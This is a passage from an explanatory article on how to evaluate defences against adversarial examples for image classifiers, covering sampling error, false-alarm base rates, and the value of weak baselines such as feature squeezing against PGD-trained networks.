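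A defence can pass Tramèr's test even if its reported score is wrong. A detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) works somewhat like feature squeezing, but adds random noise to the image and checks how much the class scores change. It passed the test because its implied accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66% at 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. But Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it by altering images so that their class scores resembled those of a clean image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to 17%, and to zero when the attack also took the random noise into account.

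### Sampling error

Researchers may test slow attacks on only a few images, and then one method can appear better than another by chance. If a method succeeds on 85 of 100 images, the standard error of the rate is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 78% to 92%. If two methods score 85% and 80% on separate samples of 100 images, the result doesn't show which is better.

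| Test images | 95% interval around 85% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points |

Xu and colleagues started from 100 images per dataset and used about half of the resulting adversarial examples to test the detector. That leaves roughly 45 successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, so the detection rate of 20.8% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The overall rate of 84.5% comes from several hundred adversarial examples, but these are versions of the same 100 images, so its margin is wider than it would be for the same number of independent examples.

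Testing both methods on the same images makes a small sample more useful. The researcher can then ignore images on which the two methods agree and count how often each succeeds where the other fails. Correcting for the effect of luck in training requires training each network several times, because a larger test set doesn't reduce that effect.

### How many alarms are real

A detector with a good detection rate can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 84.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches about 85 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images, so only 1.7% of its alarms are real.

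This problem does not show up in the usual experiments because they use about as many attacked images as clean ones. In a balanced test, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1.28% on CIFAR-10, detection fell to 61.9%, and fewer than 5% of alarms would be real at that setting. The share would be higher for a service under heavy attack, so the expected number of attacks matters when choosing a threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for a range of thresholds, so that readers can choose a threshold themselves.

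### What a lead over each baseline is worth

Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an untried attack might lower it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, since one is enough to break the defence. Years of attacks lowered the accuracy of the public PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points, so its current figure is probably about right. A new defence has not been tested this thoroughly, and its figure may be far too high. Comparisons between the two therefore tend to favour the new defence.

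Beating feature squeezing under static attacks is weak evidence that a detector is robust. The 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught only 8.2% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A new detector that caught 60% would do far better but could still fail completely against an attacker who knew about it, as Roth and colleagues' detector did.

Outperforming a well-tuned PGD-trained network under strong adaptive attacks shows much more, because few defences have held up in such a test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. The result applies only to the norm and budget tested, and it is less convincing if the attack on the new method was weak.

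A new detector that can't beat feature squeezing even under static attacks is probably not worth developing. But a method that loses to PGD training may still be useful if it trains faster or is more accurate on clean inputs.

### The case for weak baselines

Weak baselines such as feature squeezing are therefore still useful. Including feature squeezing takes little work and can reveal that an idea has failed before anyone spends weeks on adaptive attacks. It also helps check the attacks themselves. Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on defences known to be broken, and an adaptive attack that can't beat feature squeezing probably contains a mistake.

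These baselines make new results comparable with old ones only if the attacks and settings stay the same. For example, feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 review was about half that in the original paper, which used different attacks and a different network.

Readers may mistake a win over a weak baseline for evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with their 2017 paper on ten detectors. They tested the detectors against attackers who didn't know about them only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked other researchers not to cite the paper in support of such tests.

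*Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small study that students can reproduce, is more careful and treats simple input filters as partial mitigations, without claiming that they offer conclusive protection. A paper that includes feature squeezing can prevent the misunderstanding by listing the defence's accuracy under adaptive attack in the same table as that of a PGD-trained network.
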